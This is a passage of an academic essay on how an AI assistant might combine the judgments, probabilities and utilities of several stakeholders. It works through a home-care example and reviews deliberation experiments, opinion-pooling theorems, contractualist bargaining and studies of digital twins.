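The best-known AI system for deliberation is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It mediates between real people, usually in groups of five. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

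A language model then drafts many candidate statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicts how much each participant would agree with each draft, based on what that participant wrote, and the system turns the predictions into one ranking per person. It combines these rankings with a voting rule to choose which drafts to show the participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Schulze method, which compares options in pairs and can pick a winner even when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The participants rank the chosen drafts themselves to decide the winner, then write criticisms of it. The system uses the criticisms to write revised statements for another vote.

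In one experiment with 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statement to one by a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were trained and were paid for success, but they were not professionals. In the main experiments, groups became less evenly divided, as the gap between the two sides' shares of the group grew by about eight percentage points. The gap did not grow among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the statements did not simply reflect the majority's view. An online assembly of 200 people, representative of the UK population, gave similar results.

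These results concern substantive agreement, whereas the theory of single-peakedness requires only meta-agreement. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) makes the related objection that a highly ranked statement might show that people reasoned their way to common ground, or only that the machine found wording everyone could accept.

The machine also puts whole statements to a vote, never their separate premises. In the home-care case, a successful statement might read, "We all want her to be safe and respected, so the assistant should check on her again before contacting anyone." Each person could endorse that without settling *p* or *q*, so the vote would not help the assistant decide whether to book a check-up on Tuesday.

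### A parliament of moral theories

In an automated moral parliament, the delegates represent moral theories instead of people. The idea comes from philosophers' work on how to act when unsure which moral theory is correct. One delegate might represent utilitarianism, in which an action's rightness depends on its effects on well-being; another, deontology, which emphasizes duties; and a third, virtue ethics, which focuses on what a person of good character would do.

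In one design, each delegate consists of three AI models. The first drafts an answer to the question, the second edits the other delegates' drafts to better fit its own theory, and the third scores every finished answer from 0 to 1 for how well it fits that theory. The system multiplies each score by the designer's confidence in the theory and chooses the answer with the highest total.

The vote does not cover the premises. A call to the family could win because the utilitarian delegate expects it to prevent harm and the deontological delegate thinks the daughter has a right to know, but the parliament would adopt neither reason. Repeated editing could also leave incompatible reasons in the same answer. Adding a vote on *p* and *q* would not solve this, because the theories mostly disagree about the connection rule. A utilitarian might accept that a call violates the user's privacy and still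 favor it if the fall is dangerous enough.

The delegates also don't represent particular people. A weight of 40% for utilitarianism reflects the designer's confidence in the theory rather than the share of affected people who accept it. The parliament may help an assistant notice moral considerations, but it doesn't give the user or her daughter a say.

### Do language models integrate different views?

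Flechtner tested whether language models benefit from deliberation as people do. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents answered a survey twice on one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs, the agents held two rounds of discussion between the surveys. The agents ran on five families of models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, and some groups combined models from different families.

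The main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, compares how similar two participants' reasons are with how similar their policy rankings are. Each similarity is a correlation between −1 and 1. The index for a group is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations across all pairs. If two people's reasons correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.3, the gap is 0.5 and the index for that pair is 0. A group can disagree sharply and still score highly if members who share reasons also share conclusions.

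The user and the doctor in the home-care case would score badly on the index because they disagree about both premises but agree about the action. Yet they follow the same connection rule, so under an "and" rule, a low score can reflect a legitimate difference in reasons rather than poor reasoning. A higher index might still be a sign that the conflict between majorities has become less likely, because that conflict depends on pairs like this one.

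| Measure | Human assemblies | AI groups told to follow deliberative norms |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index after discussion | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity of answers before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The AI groups began with about a third as much diversity as the human groups, and discussion slightly increased it, whereas people moved closer together. Mixing model families raised the starting diversity only to about 9.5. The agents' discussions still scored about as high as human ones on an automated measure of respect and quality of argument. The index rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on contested ones such as Swiss healthcare reform, but the differences between topics are uncertain because there were only 12.

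Flechtner then gave the agents different viewpoints, drawn from clusters of real participants' answers. Across 60 discussions, this raised the starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index did not improve. Agreement among the agents increased on reasons but not on policies. Among people discussing the same topics, agreement had increased on both, and more on policies. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, but this is doubtful because such an adjustment should have raised the index. The pilot does show that giving agents different opinions is not enough to make them deliberate like people.

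If modeled stakeholders adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions, they could hide the conflict in the home-care case. The modeled doctor opposes the call because the fall seems harmless. After hearing the modeled user, it might add that a call would violate the user's privacy. The majority judgments would then be consistent, and the assistant would have a clear official reason for not calling, although the real doctor might not accept that reason.

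Todorov, Müller and colleagues found much stronger convergence in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*. Five different language models considered 1,000 dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one of two groups. Each model voted privately, and if they disagreed, they debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous from the start in 364 cases and became unanimous in 583 of the other 636.

This agreement moved the models further from human opinion. Todorov and colleagues measured how strongly features such as age or species affected the models' choices, then compared the results with a survey of millions of people. The average distance from the survey results rose from 0.209 for the models' first votes to 0.315 for the groups' final decisions. The models had replaced graded preferences with simple rules, such as always saving humans over animals. On gender and age, however, debate brought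 them closer to people's views.

Some of this change may come just from combining votes. The first figure pools 5,000 separate votes, while the second counts one decision per dilemma, and even a plain majority vote turns a three-to-two split into a single answer. Individually, the five models moved only about 0.04 further from human opinion on average, and two moved slightly closer. Their initial errors probably canceled out partly when pooled, and that benefit disappeared once debate had made their answers nearly identical. This is a reason for an assistant with several modeled stakeholders to record each one's judgments before any discussion begins.

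The human survey collected individual answers, so neither the first votes nor the final ones show what people would have chosen after debating each other. The two studies also differ in that Flechtner's agents did not have to reach a decision, while a debate in the other experiment ended early only if the models agreed. If a designer makes unanimity the goal, the models are likely to agree whatever the merits of the case.

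### Whether simulated agreement binds anyone

Suppose the three modeled stakeholders discuss the fall and all come to support a call. The real user has not heard the doctor's arguments or changed her mind. If her judgment counts because she is entitled to a say, the modeled agreement gives the assistant no new permission. At most, it predicts what she would accept after a real conversation.

Such a prediction could still matter when nobody has time to talk. Jarrett and colleagues test a digital representative by whether it leads a group to the same outcome as the person herself would have. To pass, a model has to change its position when she would, which is harder than matching her present opinions. The discussions that Flechtner studied give little reason to trust current models to do this, and agents that play different people may gradually come to sound alike. The designer would need to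 test the models against real discussions among the people they represent.

Simulated agreement is also weak evidence about the fall. If the modeled daughter and the modeled user change their minds after the modeled doctor describes delayed symptoms, the assistant has learned one medical argument. It should weigh that argument once and not count the two changes of mind as further confirmation. The argument may be useful even if it persuades nobody, because the assistant can use it to decide what to ask or check.

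Flechtner recommends using language models to support human reasoning while people keep authority over what counts as a good reason. The home-care assistant could apply this by running simulated discussions to find which judgments would change its decision, then asking the real people about them. In an emergency, it could act on the judgments it had modeled before any simulated discussion. The family could also deliberate before the next fall, perhaps with a mediator like the Habermas Machine, and agree on what the user's request for privacy covers. The assistant would then have her actual answer on *q* and would not need to simulate her being persuaded.

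## Probabilities and utilities in place of yes or no

A yes-or-no answer leaves out how sure a person is and how much the outcome matters to them. A doctor who is 55% sure the fall was harmless and one who is 99% sure both reject *p*. The home-care assistant could instead ask each modeled stakeholder how probable *p* and *q* are, and how good or bad each outcome would be. It is easier to find a compromise between numbers than between verdicts, but combining numbers has its own impossibility results.

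### Averaging probabilities

Opinion pooling combines several people's probabilities into one set. The simplest method, linear pooling, takes a weighted average, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) gives the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 50%.

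Averaging removes the contradiction from the original home-care table. If each "yes" counts as a probability of 100% and each "no" as 0%, the assistant gives *p* and *q* a probability of 67% each and gives both together 33%. These figures are consistent because they describe a one-third chance that both premises are true, a one-third chance that only *p* is, and a one-third chance that only *q* is. The contradiction returns only if the assistant turns each figure back into a "yes" or "no" by checking whether it is above 50%.

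When there are at least three possible situations, linear pooling is the only method that satisfies the probabilistic versions of independence and unanimity preservation for every combination of opinions. Independence means that the group's probability for an event depends only on the individuals' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation means that if everyone's probabilities are identical, the group adopts them. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) credits this well-known theorem to Aczél and Wagner and to McConway. With yes-or-no judgments on a richly connected agenda, the corresponding conditions allow only dictatorships, so using probabilities makes other methods possible.

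But the theorem also requires each person to have the same weight on every question, so the assistant can't give the doctor more weight on medicine and the user more on privacy. If it did, the earlier problem with dividing the premises among experts would return, and the assistant could be certain of both premises even though the doctor and the user are each certain that one of the two is false.

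### Two unrelated questions that become related

Linear pooling can also create a connection between two questions that nobody believes are connected. Suppose the daughter gives *p* and *q* a probability of 0.9 each and the doctor gives them 0.1 each. Both regard the questions as independent, meaning that learning the answer to one wouldn't change their probability for the other, so each multiplies the two probabilities to find the probability that *p* and *q* are both true.

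| | *p* | *q* | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Doctor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

If the pooled opinion also treated the questions as independent, the probability it assigned to both premises being true would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. An assistant that calls whenever that probability exceeds one-third would call at 0.41 but not at 0.25.

The right figure depends on what it is for. If the assistant thinks that one of these two people is right about everything, and has no idea which, then it should use 0.41. If it wants a compromise on two separate questions, the link between the questions is only a by-product of the arithmetic. Dietrich and List point out that some judgments of independence are accidental too, and that only those that reflect what causes what seem worth preserving. Elkin and Pettigrew take the failure to preserve independence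 more seriously, citing an argument that a group with such pooled opinions will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

The same example shows the conflict with updating on new evidence. Suppose the user explains that her request for privacy never covered emergencies, so *q* is true. If the assistant has already pooled the opinions, it divides 0.41 by 0.5 and raises its probability for *p* to 0.82. If the modeled daughter and doctor learn this before the assistant pools their opinions, they keep their probabilities for the fall, 0.9 and 0.1, and the average stays at 0.5. So whoever controls when the evidence arrives can change the result. Madansky proved in 1964 that no linear method avoids this in every case unless one person has all the weight.

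Elkin and Pettigrew see little problem in this, because they think the weights should change when news arrives. If two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, and it did win, the one who expected the win deserves more weight on today's race. By a result of Raiffa's, each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the news. Here the weights go from equal to 0.9 for the daughter and 0.1 for the doctor, and the average becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so the two procedures agree again. This change makes sense for the racegoers, since both predictions require the same skill. In the home-care case, it would cut the doctor's weight on a medical question from 0.5 to 0.1 because the doctor misjudged what the user meant by privacy.

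### Other ways to pool

Geometric pooling avoids the problem with updating. For each complete situation, such as "*p* but not *q*", it multiplies everyone's probabilities and takes the root (the square root for two people), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the daughter and the doctor, all four situations get 0.25. The assistant therefore gives a probability of 0.25 to both premises being true. When it updates on the user's explanation, it gets 0.5 for *p* whether it pools before or after the update.

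A drawback is that the answer can depend on how finely the designer divides the possibilities. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two people agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Their pooled probability of no rain is 50% if the possibilities are "rain" and "no rain", but it rises to about 51%, which neither of them believes, if heavy and light rain are separate possibilities. Also, if one person gives a situation zero probability, the whole group's probability for it is zero. When each answer in the original home-care table is taken as certain, every situation is ruled out by at least one person, so the method gives no result.

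Either kind of averaging suits people who have the same information. When people have separate evidence, Dietrich and List recommend multiplying the probabilities without taking the root. Two people who started at even odds, and who each reached 90% from different evidence, should together be about 99% sure, since 0.9 × 0.9 is 81 times 0.1 × 0.1. The real doctor and daughter may well have separate evidence, such as a medical record and a memory of earlier falls. But if the models of them work from the same sensor log, multiplying would count that log twice.

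A designer can also pool only the premises. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) divides events into basic and derivative ones, pools the basic ones first, and uses the results to constrain the others. If *p* and *q* are the basic events and their independence is an agreed constraint, the assistant again arrives at 0.25. Alternatively, the assistant could keep the whole set of opinions unmerged, which Elkin and Pettigrew find satisfies every condition on their list. But an assistant that puts the probability of the fall at "either 0.9 or 0.1" still has to decide whether to call.

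### Averages, medians and products

Averaging preserves rules that involve only sums. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, their probabilities add up to 1, and so do the averages of those probabilities. Independence is a rule about products, which averaging generally breaks. In a 2026 example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's productivity per worker, number of workers and economic output (GDP). All three agree that the first two multiply to give the third, but the averages of their estimates break this rule.

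| | Productivity per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's row is consistent, but the median (the middle estimate) for productivity times the median for workers is 2,756 billion, not 2,900 billion. The averages multiply to 3,090 billion, not 3,016 billion.

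Dietrich and List prove that the trouble arises whenever the agreed rules connect three or more variables so that some estimates conflict jointly, although any smaller selection of them would be compatible. On such problems, no method that accepts all consistent inputs, returns consistent results, treats people alike and settles each variable separately can also meet two further conditions. First, when the group splits between two complete sets of estimates, the method must not favor either because of its content. Second, the result must stay the same when someone adopts it as their own view. Averaging fails the second condition. If half a group says 10 and half says 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one person switches from 10 to 15.

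The two most contestable conditions, separate treatment of each variable and stability when someone adopts the result, matter because Dietrich and List's second theorem shows that any method nobody can manipulate must satisfy both. An expert who thinks the average is too low can raise it by reporting an exaggerated figure, but exaggerating does not move the median toward the expert. They combine the two theorems to conclude that no method meeting the remaining conditions is both consistent and safe from manipulation.

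The remaining two theorems extend Condorcet's jury theorem to estimates. The first assumes that people are independent and equally skilled, and that each has a better than even chance of not overestimating a quantity and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. The median then becomes almost certainly correct as the group grows, and its inconsistencies disappear, because the truth is consistent. Dietrich and List call these assumptions "very unrealistic", since people share evidence that can mislead all of them at once. If people merely tend to be competent, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

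On balance, they think the median "performs reasonably well". It resists manipulation, and one wild guess barely affects it. It requires only that answers can be ranked from low to high, so it also works for answers such as "unlikely" and "very likely". There is never a majority for a lower estimate or a majority for a higher one. They suggest two ways to restore consistency. One is to use the median only when, of any two people, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. The other is to take medians for the premises and calculate the rest, but the result then depends on which variables are chosen as premises. With productivity and workers as premises, GDP is 2,756 billion. With GDP and workers as premises, GDP is 2,900 billion and productivity rises from 106,000 to about 111,500 euros.

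The median is a poor choice for pooling probabilities. Suppose the daughter gives "both premises" an 80% chance, the user gives "only *p*" 80%, and the doctor gives "only *q*" 80%. Each gives 10% to each of the other two possibilities. The median for each possibility is 10%, so the three medians add up to 30%, although everyone agrees that one of the possibilities must be true. The averages are one-third each. An assistant that pools probabilities therefore has good reason to average them, even though averaging lets a person who shapes the data behind a model move the result further than the median would.

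### When everyone agrees for opposite reasons

Whether to call depends on utilities as well as probabilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for someone. A person's expected utility for an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Because this calculation multiplies beliefs by values, averaging them separately causes the same kind of problem as it does with GDP.

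Suppose the user falls again and does not object to the assistant calling her daughter, who lives two hours away and will come if called. If the fall is serious, the daughter can help, but she will insist on the hospital, which her mother dreads. If it is harmless, her mother will enjoy the visit, but the daughter will lose a day's work. The table shows how much each of them gains from a call compared with no call.

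| | Gain if serious | Gain if harmless | Probability that it is serious | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | +6 | −10 | 90% | +4.4 |
| User | −10 | +6 | 10% | +4.4 |
| Average | −2 | −2 | 50% | −2 |

Both women want the call, but if the assistant averages their beliefs and their utilities separately, it decides not to call. Weighting the beliefs differently wouldn't change the decision, since the average gain from calling is −2 whether or not the fall is serious.

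The assistant could respect their agreement by adding their expected gains, which total +8.8. But this calculation uses a 90% chance of a serious fall for the daughter's gains and 10% for the user's. If the doctor then asks how likely the assistant thinks a serious injury is, the assistant can't give an answer that fits its decision.

This is a case of a general impossibility. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if everyone has the same probabilities, and the group maximizes expected utility and follows every unanimous preference, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Mongin in 1995, showed that when beliefs differ, a group generally cannot form its own probabilities and utilities and still follow every unanimous preference, unless one person dictates. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective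 uncertainty* (2022), Mongin traced the problem to what he called spurious unanimity, in which people agree on a choice because their differences in belief and in value cancel out.

Mongin (2016), in an article he wrote in 1997, replies that the group should not follow such agreements, because people who share a preference for incompatible reasons do not give the group a reason to adopt it. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two countries that both want a war because each is confident of winning. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is not a reason to fight.

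A weaker principle from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoids this objection. It requires the group to follow unanimous preferences only in choices where people agree on the relevant probabilities. They show that this is enough to make both the group's utilities and its probabilities weighted averages of the individuals'. Their result supports the bottom row of the table, and so the decision not to call, but it also has the defects of linear pooling.

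The difficulty remains when beliefs are vaguer. A modeled stakeholder might put the chance of a serious fall between 20% and 60%, which theorists represent as a set of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proves that, with such beliefs, a variant of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting people's tastes even if everyone has the same set.

As with premise votes that lead to an action everyone rejects, overriding a unanimous preference is easier to justify when people serve as sources of information than when they are deciding about their own lives. Here the assistant can tell the user that her daughter expects a serious injury and would want the hospital, which is better than overruling the two women or silently obeying them. If the user still wants the call, her agreement no longer depends on a misunderstanding about what the visit will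 involve.

### Resource-rational contractualism

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed proposal for using utilities of this kind in AI alignment. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should settle what to do by asking what they would agree to under fair conditions. An agreement must make each party better off than they would be without one. Working out the ideal agreement takes time, information and computation, so Levine and colleagues want AI systems to approximate it and to put in effort only where the benefit justifies it.

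They offer one way to make the ideal precise, a rule from the mathematician John Nash. Each possible arrangement is scored by multiplying together each person's gain in utility over what they would have if no agreement were reached. The best arrangement has the largest product. Multiplying favors an even division. Gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9, although both pairs add up to 10. An arrangement that leaves someone with no gain scores zero. The rule must exclude arrangements that make people worse off, since two losses would multiply to a positive number.

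The system does not search for the best arrangement directly. It chooses a method, *m*, which leads to some arrangement, and it picks the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains under *m*) − (cost of using *m*).

A method's burdens include computation and the trouble of asking people questions. A slow method is worth using if the information it provides about people's utilities is likely to improve the arrangement enough to outweigh these burdens.

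The available methods differ in whether the bargaining involves real people, simulated people or stored results, and in whether it concerns the case at hand, the weight each person's welfare should have, or a general rule.

| Subject of the bargain | Real people | Simulated people | Stored results |
|---|---|---|---|
| This case | Negotiate directly | Simulate the negotiation ("virtual bargaining") | Follow a similar past case |
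| Weights on welfare | Negotiate the weights, as public health bodies do | Work out how much weight an action would imply for each person | Apply weights fixed earlier |
| A rule | Negotiate the rule, as legislatures do | Imagine everyone following the rule ("universalization") | Apply the rule |

Direct negotiation comes closest to the ideal but takes the most resources, while applying a stored rule takes the fewest and is the least accurate. A rule is a stored agreement that the system can reopen. For example, a ban on noise after 10 p.m. approximates what neighbors would agree to on most nights. If every neighbor has agreed to a New Year's party, the reason for the ban doesn't apply, so an exception is justified. Similarly, a home-care assistant might follow a fixed rule for ordinary stumbles and simulate a negotiation only after an unusual fall.

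### Testing simulated bargaining

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on invented cases, including 130 they used to develop their prompts. In these 130, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to the property of a neighbor who is away. In the hard cases, the stranger offers over a million dollars for trivial damage, such as replacing one flower with a plastic one. In the easy cases, the stranger offers a tiny sum for major damage, such as putting concrete in the drains.

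For the main test, the researchers used a language model to help write 240 cases about AI agents, half of them hard. In one hard case, an agent can rescue a project worth $1.2 million in bonuses only by retrieving a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague nobody can reach. In the easy cases, breaking a rule does serious harm for little benefit.

Four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) answered each case under four kinds of prompt.

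- The minimal prompt asked only for a "yes" or "no".
- The rule-based prompt told the model to find the most obvious rules and apply them.
- The bargaining prompt told it to list the people affected, simulate their negotiation and find the result with the greatest mutual benefit.
- The resource-rational prompt told it to bargain if the case was unusual and the stakes at least moderate, and otherwise to apply a rule.

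Rule-based thinking used little text and did well on easy cases but poorly on hard ones. Bargaining was almost always right and used the most text. The resource-rational prompt fell between the two in both accuracy and amount of text, usually applying rules in easy cases and bargaining more often in hard ones. It helped the smallest model, o4-mini, the most.

"Right" here means that the model matched answers the researchers had written. They labeled every hard case "break the rule" and every easy case "keep it", because that was the mutually beneficial result. In the bargaining prompt, they told the models to look for mutual benefit and ignore all other moral ideas, so the near-perfect score under that prompt mainly shows that the models followed instructions. It does not show that Chloe would have agreed, or that her likely agreement is enough. The test does give some evidence that a model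 can recognize when a rule fits badly, though the cases were deliberately clear. Levine and colleagues call for cases with more varied trade-offs.

The prompt also required the models to assume that every bargainer has perfect information. This avoids spurious unanimity, because people who know all the facts have no conflicting beliefs. If the daughter and the user both knew whether the fall was serious, one of them would oppose the call. But the assistant doesn't know, so it must use its own probability for *p* to work out what perfectly informed people would want. The disagreement between the modeled doctor and the modeled daughter about the fall then affects the decision only if the assistant uses their opinions as evidence.

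### Comparing gains and choosing a baseline

An assistant that ranks its options by one score never holds the contradictory majority judgments from the original case. People's disagreement then reappears in how the designer measures the score. Suppose the assistant has four options after a fall at night, with these utilities for the user and her daughter.

| Option | User | Daughter | Sum | Product of gains over silence | Product of gains over a night call |
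|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | excluded |
| Call the daughter at once | 0 | 3 | 3 | excluded | 0 |
| Text the daughter in the morning | 5 | 8 | 13 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Let the doctor check first | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | 8 × 1 = 8 |

Adding the utilities favors the text message. But if the designer had measured the user's utilities in units half as large, her numbers would double and the doctor's check would win 20 to 18. The sum is meaningful only if one unit of the user's welfare is comparable to one unit of her daughter's.

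The product does not have that problem, because doubling the user's numbers doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But the winner does depend on the baseline, which is what the assistant does if the stakeholders can't agree. The doctor's check wins if the baseline is to say nothing, and the text message wins if it is to call at once. The user is in a stronger position when silence is the default, because it already gives her most of what she wants. Choosing the baseline therefore comes close to deciding whether she has a right to keep the fall private, which is much of what the stakeholders disputed under *q*.

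Some such assumption is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when people express their welfare in numbers, as long as one person's numbers are not comparable with another's. Any one of three kinds of comparison is enough to avoid the impossibility. Adding up welfare requires comparable units. Helping whoever is worst off requires comparable levels, so that we can say whether the user is worse off than her daughter. Counting the people whose welfare falls below zero requires only a meaningful zero point for each person.

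Levine and colleagues subtract a penalty for the computation a method uses, which brings back the problem of units that the product had avoided. If the user's numbers double, the product doubles too, but the penalty stays the same. A simulation that uses a lot of computation could then look worthwhile only because of the scale on which the designer measured the user's welfare. The designer has to fix that scale before using the formula to decide how much effort a decision deserves.

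### Separating the estimates from the weights

A system can also make these comparisons without anyone choosing them. When one language model reads a plan and gives it a single score on behalf of several people, it has to estimate how well the plan serves each person and decide how much weight to give each of them. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that these weights can change with the wording of the plan.

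In one study, three language models scored 60 travel plans for groups of two, three, five or eight people. Each model scored 55 versions of each plan, which differed in presentation but not content. For one three-person plan, discussing the travelers in a different order moved one model's score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10, and another model's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance of the scores across versions was 87% greater with eight travelers than with two. With eight, it was also 2.6 times the variance from scoring an identical text repeatedly.

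To isolate the effect of the weights, Zheng and colleagues had one model generate a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveler. Going from two travelers to eight increased the variance by 58% with the model's weights, but by 20% with equal weights applied to the same satisfaction scores. Shifts in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the total variance, and most of the rest came from the satisfaction estimates. But the shifts could still matter in close cases. With eight travelers, they moved a plan's score by an average of 14% of the standard deviation across versions, and by 38% or more in the worst 5% of cases. The shifts have the most effect when some travelers are happy and others are not, since weights make no difference if everyone is equally satisfied.

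DecompR estimates each traveler's satisfaction separately and fixes the weights before the system receives any plan. A traveler gets more weight for having strict requirements, many preferences or conflicts with the others. In an example from the DecompR paper, a traveler with four firm requirements gets 67% of the weight, one with two gets 24%, and one with none gets 9%. If a plan satisfies them at 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 respectively, it scores 0.72 with equal weights but 0.55 with these, because the traveler with the most requirements is the least satisfied.

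Zheng and colleagues then trained a language model to plan trips, using different scoring methods as the reward, and tested it on 650 new tasks.

| Scoring method used in training | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 6.17 | 48.11 |
| One overall score | 6.50 | 46.42 |
| Fixed quality criteria | 6.31 | 46.61 |
| Checklist | 6.28 | 46.23 |
| DecompR | 7.07 | 49.82 |

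Every method raised group utility, but only DecompR also raised fairness. On the hardest tasks, its fairness score was 11% higher than with training on one overall score. The experiment does not show which part of the method caused the improvement, because DecompR also checks many facts with software tools instead of relying on a model's judgment, and no training run combined its separate estimates with equal weights. In the stability test, DecompR's weights did about as well as equal weights (variance grew 18% versus 20%), so fixing the weights in advance seems to matter more for stability than the choice of weights.

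The choice of weights still affects whom the system serves. Giving more weight to people with more requirements protects a traveler who cannot climb stairs, but it also rewards one who insists on expensive restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about measuring welfare by satisfied desires, which treats a person content with cheap food the same as someone satisfied only by caviar. In the home-care case, a daughter with a long list of conditions could outweigh a mother who asks only for privacy. Because DecompR calculates the weights before it scores any option, the family could at least see that imbalance and object to it before the next fall.

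## How well the models stand in for the people

The theorems assume that each judgment set is consistent and belongs to a real person. Both assumptions can fail when a language model supplies the judgments. The assistant may then reach a consistent decision that barely reflects what the daughter, the user and the doctor actually think.

### Predicting one person's answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) modeled 1,052 US adults. Each person talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life and views, and also completed surveys. The researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the 2026 revision) each person's interview and survey answers and told it to answer further questions as that person would. The table shows how often different methods matched people's answers to 150 questions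 from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

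People answer some questions differently two weeks later, so a model can hardly be expected to predict their answers with 100% accuracy. Giving models both interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy they reached with demographic facts alone and the consistency of people's own answers. The interviews and surveys did not help with games played for real money, where the models predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did.

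In another large project, Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues collected more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people and used them to build "digital twins", which are models of specific individuals. The twins were about 72% accurate on answers held back from them, or 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies, with 164 outcomes, in which many of the same people and their twins answered the same questions. The twins' accuracy, with partial credit for near misses, was 74.8%, compared with 74.6% for models given only 14 demographic facts and 73.4% for models given no information about the person. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question averaged only about 0.2.

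Accuracy can be high when correlation is low because most people give fairly typical answers. If 90% of daughters want to hear about a serious fall, a model that predicts this for every daughter is right 90% of the time but never identifies one who disagrees. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this explanation on four datasets, including both sets of twins. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model. About 61% of the variation in people's departures from the average persisted when they answered again around four weeks later, so it was not mostly noise. Most of this stable variation was specific to particular questions. The model recovered only about a tenth of it, whereas a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

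The evidence on richer personal data is mixed. Ahn and colleagues found that full survey records explained 4.4% of the variation around the average answers in the new studies, compared with 2.2% for demographic facts. Further training on people's answers made two models worse at capturing question-specific differences. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results with 500 members of a German survey panel. Accuracy rose with the amount of data, though with diminishing returns, and the best correlation was 0.59. Raw past answers also worked better than a written summary of the person. Much of the difference in results is probably because their test questions came from the same panel as the twins' data, whereas Peng and colleagues ran new studies. A home-care assistant that has never asked its user about emergencies is closer to the new studies, where prediction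 was harder.

Sounding like someone is a different skill from making the decisions they would make. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, gave a system ten years of one author's messages. Acquaintances then chatted with the system and with a friend imitating the author, and in 7 of 10 rounds they chose the system as the real author. The sample was too small to distinguish this result from chance, and the game tested style and biography, not whether the system would make the author's decisions.

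### From wrong answers to wrong decisions

Moderate errors on single questions can add up quickly. Suppose each modeled stakeholder matches its person on each premise 80% of the time, makes independent errors, and derives *r* from the connection rule. Each model then matches its person on both premises 64% of the time, and all three models do so at once only 26% of the time. In the original home-care case, where the real people's majorities conflict, the models' majorities conflict in only 30% of runs.

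These errors also affect the two voting procedures differently. If the real people voted on the premises, the assistant would call, but with the models it calls only 50% of the time. If the real people voted on the conclusion, it would not call, and the models reproduce that decision 80% of the time. Premise voting does worse here because each premise passes by only one vote, and the assistant calls only if the models preserve both majorities. If all three people accepted both premises, premise voting would be more reliable, reproducing their decision 80% of the time, compared with 70% for conclusion voting.

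### Populations with too little variety

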